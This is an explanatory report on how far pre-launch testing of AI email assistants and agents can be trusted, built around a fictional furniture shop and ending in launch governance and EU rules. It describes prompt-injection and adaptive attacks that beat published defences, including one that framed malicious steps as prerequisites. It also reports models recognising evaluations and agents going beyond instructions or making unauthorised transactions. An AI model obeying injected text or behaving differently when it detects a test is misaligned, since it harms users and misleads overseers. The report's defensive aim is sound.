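In a two-month test, people who didn't build the feature should do most of the extra testing. Outside experts can question the map and the rules as well as attack the assistant. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, and a second round lets Larkfield check whether its new refund limit works. A long test can also go out of date before it ends, because the model's developer may release a new version or Larkfield's engineers may add a tool. The final rerun therefore has to use the exact version that customers will get.

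## How far can a passed test be trusted?

A passed test is good evidence that a feature will resist attacks like the ones in the test, but much weaker evidence that it will resist an attacker who keeps inventing new ones. After repairs, Larkfield's assistant revealed no other customer's details in 200 known attacks and 300 adapted ones. Its true failure rate could still be high enough for a persistent thief to exploit, and the results apply only to the version Larkfield tested.

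### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose each attack succeeds with chance p, and no attack affects the next. The chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out a value of p if all n attacks would fail less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is roughly 3/n.

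For Larkfield's 300 adapted attacks, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. An assistant that leaked an address in 1% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of finishing the test without a leak.

Larkfield would need 3,000 clean attempts to bring the bound down to 0.1%, and 30,000 for 0.01%. At 20 cents an attempt, those tests would cost $600 and $6,000. The attacks would also have to differ, because sending the same email 3,000 times mostly tests that one email.

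Ordinary code needs fewer attempts. Larkfield's server refused all 20 direct requests for another customer's order. From those results alone, the formula would allow a failure rate of up to 15%, but the server applies the same check every time, and an engineer can read the code to confirm it. The remaining doubt is about kinds of request the tester didn't think of.

### GPT-6 Sol's 97.13%

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt independently succeeds with chance p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

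OpenAI publishes scores for how often its models resist indirect prompt injection. GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13%, so 2.87% of the attacks succeeded. The score comes from 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests, gives scores for two other models. The last two columns show the formula's results for each score.

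| Model | Attacks resisted | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.23% | 3.77% | 32% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.13% | 2.87% | 25% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | 0.21% | 2% | 19% |

In the test described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's attack model, GPT-Red, controls one message that reaches an agent through a tool and uses it to try to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for. OpenAI divides the number of successful attacks by the total number of queries to the defending model.

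A rate per query doesn't measure how many scenarios GPT-Red eventually broke, which a company would want to know before buying the system. If GPT-Red succeeded in every scenario on about the 35th query and then stopped, the rate would be close to 2.87%. It would be about the same if nearly every query succeeded in 3 scenarios out of 100 and none did in the other 97.

The score also measures the model in OpenAI's scenarios, and Larkfield's assistant would have different tools and data. Larkfield's server might block a harmful action that the model attempts, or one of the assistant's tools might allow an attack that wasn't possible in OpenAI's scenarios.

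### Why real attempts are not independent

The figures of 25% and 95% assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of how earlier attempts went. Real attempts differ from this in several ways, some of which raise the figures and some of which lower them.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success less when some tasks are more vulnerable than others. If attacks always work in 3 of 100 scenarios and never in the rest, an attacker limited to one randomly chosen scenario has a 3% chance of success, even after a thousand attempts. NIST's experiments on hijacked agents show a milder version of this effect. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. At that rate, independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 tries, but only 80% did, because attacks on some tasks kept failing.

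Attackers raise their success rate by learning from failed attempts and choosing attacks that work. If Larkfield's assistant refuses a thief's request, the thief can change the wording, move the instruction to a delivery note, or ask for a refund instead of an address. Once an attack works, the thief can repeat it or sell it, and the buyer starts with a success rate far above 2.87%.

Larkfield can lower the risk again by watching for failed attempts. If it suspends an account after three suspicious emails, a thief needs more than 30 accounts to make 100 attempts. This works only if Larkfield spots the failures, and it does little against a thief who practises on a copy of the system.

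The 3/n bound has a similar weakness, because it assumes that attempts are independent. OpenAI tested Dots, its personal agents, by having GPT-Red write a malicious email and refine it after each failure. None of the 2,638 attempts, spread over 100 such chains, succeeded. If every attempt is independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.11% per attempt. But the emails in a chain are versions of one another. If only the chains are independent, the upper bound is 3% per chain.

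GPT-Red's zero successes did not prove that Dots had no exploitable flaws. Human testers found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the instructions in response, but was still working on known vulnerabilities when it launched Dots. It judged the launch acceptable because the attacks usually took a lot of preparation, needed either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce.

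### Fixed attacks make defences look stronger

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. Several of the researchers were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' original tests had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

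In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly tries a batch of wordings, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this process with three kinds of software and also held an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

Two of the defences change only the text that the model receives. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, such as an email the agent reads, to distinguish it from the user's request. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time. But an adaptive search program succeeded more than 95% of the time, and the human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One attack beat Prompt Sandwiching by describing the malicious actions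 as steps the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task, so repeating the task didn't help.

These results don't mean a thief would succeed 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They also tested each defence on its own, while a careful company would combine several. A thief who emails Larkfield sees only the replies and may get few chances. But the human participants beat the defences by trial and error, which a thief can also use. If a supplier tells Larkfield that its filter stops 99% of attacks, Larkfield should ask whether anyone who knew about the filter has tried to get past it.

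OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a score depends on the attacks used. The model's score was perfect to three decimal places in an older fixed test that hid instructions in the output of connected services. It resisted 91% of attacks in a version with stronger attacks on search and other tools. OpenAI has since retired both tests because recent models score too well for the tests to be informative.

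### What public competitions add

If a developer trains a model on one attacker's methods and then tests it against the same attacker, the result may only show how well the model learned those methods. OpenAI trained both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to resist GPT-Red. Public competitions offer a check because the attacks come from many people who had no part in the training.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules in realistic settings, competing for prize money. In one example, a user persuaded an AI medical assistant to look up and reveal another patient's records. Participants made well over a million attempts, tens of thousands of which succeeded.

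The later competition in which participants hijacked agents based on all 13 models focused on indirect injection. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), it covered 37 kinds of harmful behaviour. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order so that participants wouldn't all attack the most famous one. They also turned off extended reasoning for most of the models, so products that leave it on may do better or worse.

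Gray Swan now repeats the exercise. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, along with a three-week bug bounty that targets agents as companies deploy them. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from the early 2026 rounds. It estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a given scenario was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

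This is a real improvement, but a smaller one than OpenAI's own test suggests. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate was one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's against GPT-Red, but about one-third against Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI's test counts single queries, while Gray Swan's counts sets of 15. Converting Gray Swan's results to single attempts with the repeated-attempt formula gives about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol, which is still only a 3.5-fold difference. Training against GPT-Red probably explains some of the gap between the two tests.

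Even the 8.5% may underestimate how often a determined attacker would succeed. People developed those attacks months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so nobody had adapted them to it.

### When the model recognises a test

A test can also mislead if the model notices it and behaves differently as a result. OpenAI looked for signs of this by replaying coding tasks from its own staff and reading the models' written reasoning. The reasoning referred to being evaluated in 8.83% of the replayed tasks for GPT-6 Astra, 4.76% for GPT-6 Sol and 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.75% in the original work.

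The good results may still reflect how the models normally behave. GPT-6 Sol's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed when OpenAI left out every task in which any of the three models had mentioned an evaluation. It still had about 37% fewer serious problems. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In OpenAI's October tests, models also reportedly sometimes mistook an obstacle that was part of the test for a prompt injection.

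Larkfield can reduce the problem with little effort. Its fake customers should have ordinary names and untidy order histories. Its test emails should arrive among hundreds of harmless ones, because a mailbox with 200 attacks in a row doesn't look like a real shop's.

### What companies do with the flaws they find

A test makes a system safer only if someone acts on the results. Cobalt sells penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a customer's systems. In figures from 2025, it rated 32% of its findings in language-model systems as serious. Customers fixed a smaller share of these findings than of those from any other type of test.

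Cobalt has an interest in both figures, because alarming results help it sell tests and unfixed flaws help it sell repeat tests. The figures also cover only companies that chose to pay for a test, and Cobalt's own testers decide what counts as serious. The low fix rate is still believable. A programmer can repair a missing login check in an afternoon, but nobody knows how to remove prompt injection from a model, and a company that rents its model can't retrain it. Some customers may have left a flaw open and limited the damage another way. If Larkfield can't stop its assistant from granting small undeserved refunds but caps them at one per customer a year, a strict count would still list the flaw as unfixed.

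A company that reports a passed test should therefore state which flaws it fixed, which it contained and which it accepted. OpenAI partly did this in its report on Dots by admitting that known vulnerabilities remained, though it didn't list them.

### What makes a pass expire

Larkfield's results cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and data, attacked with the methods its tester knew. The results can become outdated if any of these change.

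| Change | Example at Larkfield | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier updates the rented model | All injection tests and a sample of ordinary emails |
| New instructions | Somebody shortens the system prompt | The same tests |
| New tool or permission | The assistant can issue gift vouchers | Permission checks on vouchers, and attacks that aim for them |
| New data | The assistant starts reading product reviews | Injections hidden in reviews |
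| New attack | A researcher publishes a new technique | That technique, through every route into the model |

Model versions change quickly. OpenAI published GPT-6 Sol's score on 7 October 2026 and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next Sol, less than six weeks later, on 17 November. A model's name also may not be enough to identify which version a company tested. In summer 2026, OpenAI was using July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in different products at the same time.

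A newer version may also be easier to attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol. GPT-6 Luna's October score of 95.80% implies a rate of 4.20%. OpenAI may have made the test harder since then, but a company switching between the two models couldn't assume its old results still held. Larkfield should ask its supplier for a version that won't change without notice, and test any replacement before moving to it.

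An agent's instructions can matter as much as its model. OpenAI tested agents on workplace tasks with ambiguous requests, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy and 7.4% with it. An employee who deleted the policy to make the agent faster would remove most of the protection without changing any code.

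Longer use can have a similar effect. OpenAI tested Dots on series of tasks. When it increased the number of tasks between the first and last from five to ten, the share of runs in which the agent went moderately beyond its instructions rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. None of those cases was severe, but a test made up of single short tasks would have missed the increase.

A passed test can become outdated when a new attack is discovered, even if the company has changed nothing. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-Red discovered "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which imitate the reasoning a model writes for itself before it answers. They succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. A company could have tested a feature based on that model against every technique then known and still had no defence against this one. The attacks succeed less than 10% of the time against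 GPT-5.6 Sol, so in this case a newer model version fixed most of the problem.

### Does testing before launch give false comfort?

A sceptic could argue that testing makes companies less safe. Managers at Larkfield see 0 successes in 300 attempts and give the assistant a power they would otherwise have withheld. Attackers then have months to find an attack that works, while the tester had only two days. The specialists who designed the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* measured success rates near zero and were wrong by more than 90 percentage points, so a furniture shop can also be wrong about its assistant.

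Testing is still useful because many attacks exploit flaws that are easy to find. One person with two mailboxes could have found the missing check behind the Instagram thefts, and Google could have tried Rehberger's published attacks on Antigravity before its launch. Models have also become much better at resisting known attacks. The attacks in OpenAI's older test of connected services fooled GPT-5.1 about a third of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them. Removing the easy attacks forces criminals to work harder, as the longer time needed to jailbreak well-defended models also suggests.

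Test results can also help a company decide which powers to withhold from an assistant, because a success rate for attacks that is tolerable when refunds are small can be disastrous when they are large. In Larkfield's final test, adapted attacks won an undeserved refund 4% of the time. With refunds limited to $20, each attack email would cost the company 80 cents on average. If the assistant could refund a $1,000 armchair, each email would cost $40, and a thief can send emails almost for free.

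The evidence supports the sceptic's objection to using a good score to justify giving a feature a dangerous power. A successful attack in testing proves that the feature can be attacked, but a run of failed attacks proves much less, particularly when the attacks are old or similar to one another. But the claim that testing makes companies more reckless is a guess about how managers behave, and nobody has measured whether tested features launch with more powers than untested ones. The case for testing for easily found flaws is stronger, because criminals have used such flaws and the tests cost little.

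Willison is similarly cautious about an unusually good result. In a public challenge he describes, people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and every attempt failed. If the attempts had been independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.05%. Willison takes the result as a sign that the developers' training is working, but he still advises against launching a system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

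## Who should decide that an AI feature may launch, and on what terms?

The manager whose department would bear the losses should decide whether an AI feature launches, after someone outside the team that built it has confirmed the test results. If a stranger could use the feature to reach money or private data, the head of security should also be able to block the launch. Tests miss some flaws, so most approvals should carry conditions that limit the damage a missed flaw can do.

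### Splitting the decision

If Larkfield lets the engineers who built its email assistant decide, the people judging the test results will also have a launch date to meet. The head of security has an incentive to delay, because colleagues will blame them for a theft but rarely credit them with a successful launch. A committee can balance these incentives, but each member may assume that someone else has read the results.

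Larkfield therefore gives each person a separate job. The tester reports the test results. The head of security signs to confirm that the evidence is complete and that the company can contain the remaining flaws. The head of support, whose budget pays for wrongful refunds, signs to accept the remaining risk. Only the chief executive can overrule a refusal to sign, and must do so in writing after seeing the same results.

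Even the chief executive can't overrule a refusal to launch if a test shows that strangers can get into customers' accounts. Larkfield has to repair the flaw or launch without the tool that exposes it, because customers would bear most of the loss from a break-in and have no say in the decision.

### Three tiers of evidence

Larkfield sorts features into three tiers based on the same three questions it used to rank them for testing, which cover input, private data and irreversible actions. Requiring two weeks of testing for every feature would waste most of that time.

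| Tier | Example | Evidence | Who signs | Who may overrule a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Marketing writer whose text staff check | Short description of inputs, data and tools, with a few trial runs | The team's manager | Head of security |
| Medium | Document search with no route to the outside | Permission tests, known injections and a check for exposed components | Head of the department that uses it, and a security tester | Head of security |
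| High | Email assistant that issues refunds | The full two-week test, including adapted attacks and a rerun, plus a working off switch | Head of the department that bears the losses, and head of security | Chief executive, in writing |

A feature belongs in the high tier if a stranger's text could lead to an irreversible action, or if the feature combines strangers' text and private data with a way to send data out. Document search would therefore move up a tier if its answers could load images from the web. A pharmacy chatbot that recommends doses also belongs there, even without tools.

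Teams have a reason to describe their features as harmless, so a security tester at Larkfield checks a random tenth of the low-tier descriptions against the actual settings. Any feature that gains a tool or a new source of data goes back through the gate.

Naming the reviewer matters as much as setting the tiers. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof that somebody oversees an AI system. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and whom to contact next. At Larkfield, "the security team approved it" would not be enough, because nobody could tell who had read the results.

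### Exceptions that end by themselves

If a team can't meet a requirement before launch, the signers can still approve the feature by granting an exception. The exception records the unmet requirement, the worst plausible loss, the temporary protection, who is responsible for the repair, and when permission ends.

Larkfield allows exceptions of up to 30 days. They end sooner if somebody changes the model, instructions, tools or data, because the signers accepted the risk of a particular version. When an exception ends, the software switches off the capability it covered. A reminder email would be easier to set up, but a busy team could ignore it and the exception would become permanent.

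The signers can't renew an exception. Renewal requests go to the next person up, who for a high-tier feature is the chief executive. The chief executive also receives a monthly list of every open exception. A team that appears on the list every month probably needs more engineers or a later launch date.

### Larkfield's assistant at the gate

Suppose the signers meet on Friday 27 February 2026, after the two-week test and before the launch planned for Monday.

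The repaired version revealed no other customer's details, but 4% of the adapted attacks still resulted in an undeserved refund of up to $20. The engineers haven't finished the code that will limit each customer to one refund without a return per year.

The head of support wants to launch with refunds, which customers ask for constantly. The head of security points out that a thief who sent 1,000 such emails a day could expect about 40 refunds, worth up to $800. They agree to launch without refunds and add them once the limit works. They also agree that once refunds without a return total $100 in a day, staff will handle the rest. This keeps the loss to $100 a day even if a new attack succeeds every time.

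High-tier features need a model version that won't change without notice. This is the only requirement still unmet, because Larkfield's supplier can't provide such a version until the middle of March. The signers grant an exception until 20 March. Until then, the tester's saved attacks run against the copy every night, and the assistant stops looking up orders if any attack reveals another customer's details.

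The result is a conditional approval with four stages:

| Start | Customers | What the assistant may do | Condition for starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 5% | Look up orders and draft replies, which staff send | Somebody has tested the off switch |
| 16 March | 20% | Send replies about orders itself | No other customer's details in 500 drafts |
| 30 March | 20% | Issue refunds within the limits, and propose address changes for staff to approve | The yearly refund limit works and has survived new attacks |
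| 27 April | All | The same | Four weeks without an unexplained loss |

Every new power needs the same two signatures, but the signers only have to review evidence about what has changed. If the conditions aren't met on the planned date, the assistant stays at its current stage.

These terms would also have stopped the thief in the original story who redirected an armchair on 20 April. The server would have rejected a change to another customer's order. If that check had failed, an employee would still have had to approve the new address.

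### Limiting the harm from missed flaws

Starting with 5% of customers limits a theft to their records only if the assistant can't reach anyone else's. Larkfield's order lookup originally used a key that opened every customer's records, so a thief with one account in the first group could have reached all of them. Larkfield now gives the assistant a key that works only for customers in the current group. If Larkfield has 100,000 customers, a flaw that exposes every record the assistant can reach would expose the records of 5,000 customers in the first group.

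The first stage is also better at revealing accidents than attacks. If the emails are typical and none of 500 drafts leaks details, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the leak rate in ordinary use. But thieves may not bother with an assistant that can't issue refunds, so two weeks without incident are poor evidence of how well it will withstand attacks once it can issue refunds.

Read-only access prevents wrongful changes but not leaks. An assistant that can look up an order and send a reply can still send the order details to the wrong person. So staff send the replies in the first stage, and the assistant can send its own only from the second.

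#### Approval for the few actions that need it

Employees who approve hundreds of requests a day soon stop reading them. Larkfield expects about ten address changes a day, which one person can check properly. The approval screen shows the old address, the new address and the sender's account directly from the database, because a summary written by the model could include the attacker's false claims.

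A delay can make some actions reversible. Larkfield emails the customer whenever an address changes and holds the parcel for a day. The notice goes to the email address that was already on the account, since one sent to a new address might reach only the thief.

For the actions that nobody approves individually, Larkfield relies on the ownership check and the refund limits in its ordinary code.

#### Logs and the off switch

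Somebody has to watch the logs from the first hour on 2 March. Larkfield sets alarms for replies that contain an address from another account, repeated failed tool calls, and several refund requests from one sender. An hour after launch, the tester sends a harmless email that should set off an alarm. If nobody phones the tester within 15 minutes, Larkfield pauses the launch, because the company would probably miss a real attack too.

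The person on duty can switch off the assistant without asking anyone. Meta disabled its support tool on the day it discovered the Instagram thefts, but a company that has to reach a senior manager on a Sunday may take much longer. Suppose an unnecessary shutdown costs Larkfield $300 in overtime and another hour of a real attack costs $3,000. Switching the assistant off is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 10%, so the employee shouldn't wait to be sure.

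The switch sends customers' emails to staff and cancels the assistant's keys. It leaves the support mailbox open because people will hesitate to use a switch that stops all customer service. Both signers must agree to turn the assistant back on, and they need to know what caused the alarm before they do.

### Patching exposed components within hours

A staged launch offers little protection against a flaw in a public server, because attackers can connect to it without being customers. Attackers reached Sysdig's decoys within about 10 to 20 hours of GitHub's listings, and Larkfield sets its deadlines accordingly:

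| Who can reach the component? | Does the attacker need a login? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet | No | 4 hours to install the fix or cut off outside access |
| Anyone on the internet | Yes | 24 hours |
| Staff only | Either | 7 days, or sooner if attackers may already be inside |

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but a company that works only office hours can't meet the first deadline. The marimo advisory came out late in the evening, London time, and the first attack came before 9 the next morning. Larkfield needs automatic alerts for the components on its list, and someone with the authority to disconnect a server at night. Disconnecting a server usually takes minutes, whereas installing a new version may break the feature.

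After installing a fix, the engineers run the published attack against their own copy, because Langflow's first supposedly fixed version was still vulnerable. They also replace any keys the server held while it was exposed, since a patch doesn't cancel stolen keys.

ComplexDiscovery's *Twenty-Two Seconds to Hand-Off*, an article on Mandiant's 2026 report, warns that companies with monthly patch cycles may fall behind attackers who exploit flaws before suppliers can respond. Even daily patching wouldn't help when no patch exists. Larkfield can instead turn off the faulty function, put a login in front of it, or allow connections only from known addresses. If none of these is possible, it should take the feature offline until there is a fix.

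The engineers should also search the logs from before the advisory appeared, because attackers may already have known about the flaw. If Larkfield keeps the component running behind a temporary protection, it needs an exception with an end date, as it would for any other unmet requirement.

### AI features that a company buys

Many AI features arrive inside software that a company already uses. Suppose the supplier of Larkfield's accounting software adds an assistant in an update and switches it on for every customer. No team at Larkfield built it, so nobody submits it for launch approval. Yet the assistant can read invoices from strangers and see the company's bank details.

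Larkfield first needs a list of its AI features. The Hacker News' *How to Secure Enterprise AI* (2026), which promotes a guide by the security company Sygnia, lists plugins, suppliers' tools and employees' workarounds among the ways AI enters a company. ComplexDiscovery reports that Mandiant found companies often have no list of the components in their AI systems, or don't maintain the one they have. Larkfield can find many features by checking invoices, browser extensions and the apps connected to its email accounts. It should also ask staff what they use, and promise not to punish anyone who answers honestly.

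For each product, one employee reads the supplier's update notices and keeps new AI features off until they have been through the gate. Some suppliers offer a setting for this. Larkfield can ask the others for a contract term requiring 30 days' notice. Larkfield should delay only the new features, because the same update may contain urgent security fixes.

#### Reviewing permissions

Larkfield also needs to know whose access the assistant uses. If it searches with the permissions of the employee who asks, it can find every file that a colleague has shared too widely. Those files were already exposed, but few people would have come across them. A tester can log in as a junior employee and ask for salaries, contracts and passwords. If the assistant finds them, Larkfield has to correct the permissions on those files before turning the assistant on.

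An assistant with its own account needs a different test. The supplier may have given that account access to everything so that the product works for every customer. Larkfield should remove any access its own staff don't need, starting with permission to send messages or change payments.

#### What to ask the supplier

| Question | An answer that helps little | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| How did you test for prompt injection? | "We use industry-leading protection" | The number of attempts, who made them, and whether they adapted their attacks |
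| Which known flaws remain? | "None" | A list of those fixed, contained and accepted |
| Can we turn off individual tools? | "You can turn off the assistant" | A separate setting for each tool |
| What can we see in the logs? | A monthly usage report | Every tool call, in a form that Larkfield can search |
| When will you tell us about an attack or a new model? | "Promptly" | A number of hours for attacks and days for model changes |

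Larkfield should ask the supplier for permission to run its own tests, since attacking the supplier's servers without it may break the contract or the law. It can then set up two accounts with invented records, send one of them an invoice containing a harmless hidden instruction, and see whether the assistant follows it. This tests the settings Larkfield will use, though it won't reveal how the supplier built the feature.

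A furniture shop like Larkfield has little power to negotiate with a large software company. If the supplier won't explain how it tested an assistant that reads strangers' invoices, Larkfield can still leave the feature off or block its access to the bank details.

### What the rules require in late 2026

No rule described here requires Larkfield to use this particular gate. The main European laws place different duties on companies that sell AI products than on companies that use them, and some of the most relevant duties don't apply yet.

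| Document | Status in December 2026 | Sellers or developers | Users or operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law, with reporting duties since 11 September 2026 and most others from 11 December 2027 | Report exploited flaws, and later assess risks and test products | No duty to report unless they are also manufacturers |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Law, but these duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Make systems resistant to attack | Assign oversight, monitor, suspend use if necessary and keep logs |
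| UK code of practice | Voluntary | Follow its principles for developers | Follow its principles for operators |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Meet its minimum requirements | Meet those that apply to them |
| NIST's frameworks | Voluntary | Use them to organise work on risk | The same |

#### Reporting exploited flaws

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notice. Manufacturers must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how users can protect themselves.

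The duty covers products that were already on the market, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says a customer's complaint or a news report can start the time limit, so a manufacturer needs to decide in advance who judges whether a report is credible. A harmless demonstration like Mindgard's attack on Antigravity wouldn't trigger this duty by itself, because no criminal had used the flaw.

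NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the reporting duty has begun, but says that it applies to "all entities". The Act itself refers more narrowly to manufacturers, as does the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

The Act also leaves out many AI features. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July guidance, explains that software that runs remotely and that users only access usually falls outside the Act. Larkfield's email assistant probably wouldn't be covered, so the Act is more relevant to something like a coding agent that developers install on their computers, which fits the definition much better. Remote processing is covered if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. If Larkfield sold an app in the EU with the assistant built in, the part on its servers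 could be covered too. The guidance isn't binding, so a company near the boundary needs legal advice.

From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to assess security risks and take care that third-party components, including free ones, don't weaken their products. Orrick reports that they will need to test regularly, and that rerunning the same tests without considering new threats won't be enough. A manufacturer that keeps testing with the same list of old prompt injections could therefore fall short of the guidance even if its product passes every time.

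#### The AI Act's new dates

The AI Act's main cybersecurity duties apply to "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI used in employment, education and credit assessment among its examples. Larkfield's support assistant is probably not high-risk, but a tool that ranked Larkfield's job applicants would be.

Guides written before July 2026 may give the wrong dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Most systems that enter the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A supplier could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and avoid the new duties until it changed the design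 significantly. However, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The European Commission's *Article 15* will require sellers to make high-risk AI systems resistant to outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the defences must cover inputs designed to make the model err. An email that tricks a model into changing a job applicant's ranking seems to be covered, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection. Products that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can count as meeting this part of the AI Act, provided the manufacturer's declaration shows the required level of protection.

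The European Commission's *Article 26* describes separate duties for organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Larkfield's gate would help with most of these duties, because it already names a responsible person and lets someone on duty turn the feature off.

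Data protection law can apply to an AI feature regardless of its risk category under the AI Act. A support assistant that the Act treats as low-risk may still cause a reportable data breach if it leaks customers' addresses.

#### Voluntary codes and standards

The UK government's code of practice for AI security is voluntary. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), its 13 principles cover different stages of a system's life and are addressed mainly to the developers who build AI systems and the operators who use them. Larkfield is in both groups because it builds an assistant on a rented model and runs it.

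The code formed part of the basis for EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The standard, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), sets minimum requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). When the UK government published the code in January 2025, the responsible department, DSIT (2025), promised to update it to match the standard.

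A contract can make a voluntary standard binding. If Larkfield's contract requires its supplier to meet EN 304 223, the supplier has to comply. This is probably the most practical use of the standard for a small buyer, which can cite its requirements instead of writing its own.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, which could help a large company assign responsibilities across many teams. It doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or specify who approves a launch, so Larkfield would still need its own launch gate.

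### How many organisations check AI tools first?

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of organisations in a large survey have some process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. 40% of the organisations surveyed review their tools periodically, and 24% assess them only once. The rest have no such process or don't know of one.

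The World Economic Forum surveyed people between 25 August and 1 October 2025 and kept 804 qualified responses from 92 countries. The respondents included 316 heads of information security, 105 chief executives and 123 other senior executives. The rest included academics, members of civil society and public-sector security leaders. The respondents probably pay more attention to security than people at the average company, so the true share for all companies may be lower.

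The 27-point increase is also probably real in part, but the surveys can't show its exact size. The earlier figure comes from the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), which had only 321 qualified respondents. With random samples, the margins of error would have been about 5 percentage points for the first survey and 3 for the second, far too small to explain the rise. But neither sample appears to have been random, and the second survey may have reached organisations that were already more careful.

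The respondents described their own organisations, and a "process" could mean two weeks of adapted attacks or a form the supplier fills in. The survey therefore doesn't show that 64% of organisations would have found a flaw like the one in Meta's assistant. The 24% that assess a tool only once could also miss flaws introduced by a later change of model or permissions.

### The case against heavy gates

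A slow approval process costs money and can make a company less secure. If Larkfield takes a month to approve a harmless writing tool, its marketing staff may paste customers' complaints into a free chatbot instead. The company would then have no contract with the supplier, no logs and no idea where the data went. If the process is too burdensome, teams may also learn which answers get a form approved, and managers may sign it without asking for a test.

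The evidence for these worries is weak. The World Economic Forum warns that too many controls create friction but doesn't measure how much. The Hacker News reports that 67% of executives believe unapproved AI tools have already caused a breach at their organisation. That figure appears in promotional material for a security company and measures executives' beliefs, not confirmed breaches. It also doesn't show that slow approval drove staff to those tools. Staff may have used them because nobody had offered an approved one.

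Setting the length of each review by risk tier addresses much of the complaint about delay. Suppose Larkfield launches 20 AI features in a year, of which 14 are low-tier, four medium and two high. Reviewing each for ten days would take 200 working days. If low-tier reviews take half a day, medium three days and high ten days, the total falls to 39 working days, and the two high-tier features still get the full test.

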